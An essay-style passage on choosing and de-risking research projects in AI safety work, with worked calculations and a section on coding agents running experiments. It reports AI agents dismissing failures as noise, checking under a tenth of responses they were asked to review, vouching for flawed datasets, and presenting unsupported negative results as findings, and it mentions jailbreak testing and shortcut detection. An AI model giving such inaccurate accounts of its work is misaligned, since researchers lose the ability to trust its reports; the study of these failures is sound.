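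In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Garrett, Chu and Johannes describe spending their first week under Wentworth at MATS on project selection, including a whole day on strategies for coming up with good projects. They chose to look for a general way to turn intuitive concepts, such as roundness, into precise mathematical ones, hoping it would later work for concepts that matter to alignment, such as agency. For top-down work like this, it is hard to see what a quick experiment on the first day would have added.

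Kane's team took much longer to choose, but ran experiments throughout. Team Shard, led by Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, spent about 5 of its 12 weeks exploring projects and running small de-risking tests until the fellows found one that excited them. Kane's impression is that most teams spend at most two weeks looking at one or two projects. Every Thursday the fellows had just under an hour to present the week's experiments and plan new ones with their mentors. Kane found these meetings extremely valuable but sometimes "a little soul-crushing", because a full day's work could turn out to have been doomed from the start.

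Kane was glad of the long search, though one fellow's account can't show that it led to a better project than an early commitment would have. The search also left less time for the project itself. Perez points out that every project takes a fixed amount of time for reading, meetings and learning the code, and that this amount is larger for someone new to the field. Team Shard's fellows had seven weeks left to do all this and produce something. In a ten-week round like the one in autumn 2026, they would have had five.

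## Where the two views part, and what the evidence shows

Both sides want researchers to find out early if a project is doomed. They disagree about what to build to find this out and what to do when the first result is bad. Coding agents have led to a newer disagreement about whether running experiments is still the slow part of research.

### The riskiest part or the whole pipeline

Perez takes the principle of reducing uncertainty quickly from Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*. But for a project with several parts that must all succeed, Steinhardt's rule is to start with the part that has the highest chance of failure per unit of time, rather than with a rough version of everything. He used to do the easy parts first, and would often then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to throw the earlier work away. Starting with the hardest part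 isn't always better, because a part may seem hard only because it takes a long time.

Suppose a part takes time *T* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a failure is equally likely to appear at any moment of the work. The part's failure rate is then −log(*p*)/*T*. In one of Steinhardt's examples, a long but familiar calculation takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, while an unfamiliar task takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. The rates are about 0.009 and 0.22 per hour, so the unfamiliar task comes first by a wide margin. He made these numbers up and warns that nobody can estimate real ones so well.

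Steinhardt says he made little research progress for over a year before working this way, and then completed a project every four months on average. He expects the approach to at least double the output of anyone who isn't already doing something similar. But he says other changes also contributed, and he would have been gaining experience anyway.

Michael Bernstein gives similar advice in *Velocity in Research*, his slides for a Stanford computer-science course. Each week, students should pick the biggest unanswered question in their project, decide what is essential to answering it, and fake or skip everything else. He tells them not to build "a mockup or a scale model". One of his own projects used a learning algorithm to discover how a team works best, for instance with or without a hierarchy. The main doubt was whether the algorithm would settle on an answer quickly enough to be useful.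 Before building anything a real team could use, the researchers simulated some teams using roughly plausible numbers and found that the algorithm might.

In experiments on language models, this advice and Perez's often lead to the same first test, because a researcher can rarely study the riskiest part alone. Even a first test of many-shot jailbreaking needs some harmful questions and some way of judging the answers. Steinhardt suggests building prototypes with "cheating" versions of the parts that are hard to build. If one part is the main source of doubt, he would consider cheating on all the others. Doing this for the jailbreak would produce the crude end-to-end version.

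The two views lead to different advice when a crude version leaves out the part in doubt. If the project depends on a second model judging thousands of answers as well as people would, a rough run with a human judge would not test whether it can. Under Steinhardt's rule, the researcher would test the second model first.

A rough version of the whole is more useful when the parts depend on each other. Steinhardt points out that if any of three parts of an experiment is wrong, the method may not work, so he gets no signal until he has several things right at once. With ten ways of doing each part, a researcher has 30 options to try if they can test the parts separately, and 1,000 if they can only test them together. A rough version of the whole is also more useful when the researcher doesn't know which part is weak, as in Ng's face-recognition example.

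### A project with three uncertain parts

Suppose a fellow's project needs three things to succeed. The first is data, which takes three days to prepare and works out 90% of the time. The second is an effect in the model, which takes two days to test properly and is there 40% of the time. The third is a sound evaluation, which takes three days and works out 95% of the time. If any of these fails, the fellow drops the project and starts another with the same odds.

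Working in that order takes 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 3 ≈ 5.9 days per project on average, since the fellow reaches the later parts only if the earlier ones succeed. All three succeed in 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 34% of projects, so the fellow spends an average of about 17.2 days per successful project.

Now the fellow adds a one-day rough pass at the start. It rejects 80% of the projects where the effect is missing, but also 10% of those where the effect is real. About 48% of projects survive, and the effect is real in three-quarters of them. Even with the good projects lost, the average time falls to 4.3 days per project and 13.9 days per success.

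If the fellow can test the effect properly before preparing the data, Steinhardt's rule does better still. That order also takes 4.3 days per project, but it loses no good ideas, so each success takes 12.5 days.

The result changes if the fellow has no idea where the weakness is. Suppose each part has a 70% chance of success, which leaves the overall odds at about 34%. Suppose also that the rough pass catches 80% of doomed projects, whichever part is at fault. The table gives the average days per successful project in both cases.

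| Order of work | The effect is the weak part | All parts are equally risky |
|---|---|---|
| Data, effect, evaluation | 17.2 | 17.1 |
| Effect first, then data and evaluation | 12.5 | 16.2 |
| One-day rough pass, then data, effect, evaluation | 13.9 | 13.3 |

In this second case, testing the effect first helps only because it is the quickest part, while the rough pass saves almost four days. A newcomer is more likely than an experienced researcher to be in this position.

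These calculations assume that each part either works or fails permanently. Real experiments allow repeated attempts, and Smirnov, Tsetlin and Zorc (2026) analyse what that changes in *Moonshots, Monkeys, and Pedestals*, a preliminary draft. The title comes from a story told by Astro Teller of Google X. Someone who has to build a pedestal and train a monkey to stand on it reciting Shakespeare should train the monkey first, because the pedestal is worthless without a trained monkey. Smirnov and colleagues confirm a version of this for the case where each part gets one attempt, in which the part with the highest chance of failure per unit of cost comes first.

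When the researcher can keep trying, a lack of success lowers their confidence only gradually. Smirnov and colleagues find that if the reward is large enough compared with the costs, the researcher should start with whichever part they would finish soonest if it is possible. That can be the pedestal, provided there is some doubt about whether it can be built. This fits Neel Nanda's habit of doing the quick experiments first. In the model, though, the parts are independent, and the researcher cannot try a crude version of all of them together.

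### False alarms

The rough pass in the worked case is fairly accurate. If it gave false alarms 30% of the time, the time per success would rise from 13.9 days to 15.4, and at about 45% the fellow would do just as well without the rough pass.

A crude pipeline can easily reach a false alarm rate of 45%. Suppose it has three crude parts, each good enough 80% of the time, and a fault in any one of them can hide a real effect. If the faults are independent, all three parts are good enough only 51% of the time, so the test gives a false alarm by missing a real effect 49% of the time. If each part is good enough 90% of the time, the false alarm rate is 27%. Every part can be rough, but a researcher can't be careless about all of them.

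Small samples are one source of false alarms. When the true rate is near 50%, a measurement from 50 independent examples has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 300 examples, Perez's minimum, the margin is about 6 points, and with 1,000 it is about 3.

How much this affects a decision depends on the size of the effect. The fellow in the invented example earlier planned to drop the idea if the gap between the two conditions was less than ten points. If the true rates are 20% and 5%, a gap of 15 points, the fellow would wrongly drop the idea about 18% of the time with one response to each of 50 questions per condition, and about 2% of the time with 300 questions. Fifty questions per condition are enough to find a gap of 40 points, so the smaller test is still a sensible start for someone hoping for a large effect.

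Undertrained models can also give misleading results, and extra test questions don't fix this. A model fine-tuned on 200 examples may show no effect because it has barely changed. This is why the commenter on Hughes and Perez's text wants at least 1,000 training examples before anyone gives up. A badly chosen learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, can produce the same misleading result.

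A cheating prototype can make a failure more convincing. Steinhardt uses such prototypes to measure a "ceiling", an upper limit on how well a system could do. Suppose the fellow wants to train a model to recognise mistaken objections, hoping it will then stop giving in to them. In the prototype, the fellow tells the model which objections are mistaken. If it gives in anyway, better recognition probably won't solve the problem, and the fellow has learned this without training the model. If it stands firm, recognition would be useful, but the fellow still doesn't know whether training can teach it.

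### After a bad first result

Bernstein and Perez disagree most clearly about what to do when the first attempt fails. Bernstein says that nearly every project has a "swamp", a long stretch in which the model performs badly or the engineering keeps going wrong. He thinks people typically abandon a project after a week in the swamp because they believe they have found a fatal flaw. He warns that the next project will have a swamp too, so they should learn to get out of one by trying many ideas quickly. He says he would be thrilled with a student who had tried a lot of creative ideas that all failed, because the student would have learned a lot from them.

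Perez agrees that failed experiments are valuable when they teach something, but he is much more willing to drop a project. He considers it "totally fine and great" to switch when a project reaches diminishing returns, and he thinks people who talk to others about projects usually find plenty of exciting ones. A comment beneath his tips recommends Bernstein's slides, and a reply there explains the difference. According to the reply, language models are improving so fast that easy discoveries are unusually common, so a researcher who is stuck has probably used up the easy ones on that problem and should look elsewhere.

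In the worked case, with a 10% false alarm rate, a failed rough pass lowers the chance that the effect is real from 40% to about 8%, so a fresh idea, still at 40%, looks much better. If the fellow instead gave every failed idea a second one-day test, changed enough that it wouldn't fail for the same reason, the time per success would rise from 13.9 days to 16.3.

But that assumes a new project takes no time to find and start. If it takes more than about eight days, the second test is worth running. This threshold also depends heavily on the quality of the test. With 45% false alarms, a failed pass lowers the chance of a real effect only to 27%, and the second test is worth running once a new project takes about one day to find and start.

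Switching quickly makes sense for someone who has a reliable test and a mentor with a list of other ideas. Many newcomers have neither, and Kane's team took five weeks to settle on a project even with two mentors.

Persistence can also waste time. Steinhardt recalls spending months on different approaches to a problem before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, which he could have seen from the data he had after a couple of weeks. He now asks why each attempt failed before trying the next. He regards one failed experiment as weak evidence against a broad idea, since it may have tested only 0.1% of the ways of carrying that idea out. He would rule an idea out given a good argument that every version will meet the same obstacle, but not because he felt less motivated after a few failures.

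The commenter who recommended Bernstein doubts that this works in deep learning, where it may be impossible to disprove an abstract idea and where researchers learn little from one failure about the next. On that view, they should try many distinct approaches until one produces an insight that generalizes. Even so, an hour spent looking for the cause of a failure is short compared with a new project. A second test is needed if the grader was broken, but it is much harder to justify if the fellow reads fifty answers and finds the model doing exactly what the idea ruled out.

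### When an agent runs the experiment

Coding agents have made first attempts much faster and cheaper. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel describes experimental work that a Gemini model did in fifteen minutes for less than a dollar. The work included the analysis, the plots and some follow-up runs, and would have taken Raffel or a student a day or two.

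In the worked case, cutting the rough pass from a day to a quarter of a day lowers the time per success from 13.9 days to 11.5, which is better than testing the effect first. This assumes the quicker test is just as accurate. If nobody checks it carefully and it catches only 40% of the missing effects instead of 80%, the time per success rises to 15.2 days, and the fellow would have done better with the slower test. If agents also speed up every later stage, all these figures shrink, but an unchecked test still wastes some of the time saved.

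Kane's experience at MATS in early 2026 suggests that accuracy does suffer. Besides the four flawed experiments and the reviews that were supposed to be blind but weren't, Kane describes Claude dismissing two failures out of four as probable noise. When asked to check a long list of responses one by one, it often looked at fewer than a tenth of them. It also vouched for datasets that Kane later read and found didn't clearly show the intended behaviour. These are one fellow's recollections of models that Anthropic has since replaced.

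Newer models had similar trouble in a more formal test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, computing power and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

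The agents failed by treating crude results as final answers. They proposed directions close to those of the original authors, then rejected their hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or made-up datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. In their final papers, they presented negative results as real findings, though the tests were too small to support them.

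The agents had enough time and money for a better test, since both finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers also raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding agent, nearly all of the same failures appeared, which makes it less likely that one model or one piece of software caused them. Still, two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach.

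Agents do much better when people define success in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults in small models, such as deception and giving in to users. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and was then scored automatically. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

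The humans could not revise their proposals after seeing a result, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Luck also inflates the agents' score, because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the methods also worked on a test the agents never saw and on larger models, so luck can't explain all of the improvement.

The agents could run this many quick attempts because much of the checking was already in place. Chen and colleagues validated the benchmarks beforehand, kept one hidden, and required a written description of each method before its result was known. A second model read the code for shortcuts, and a separate program scored the results. They chose three to five benchmarks for each fault so that a method couldn't succeed by exploiting the quirks of one. When they let agents optimize for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.
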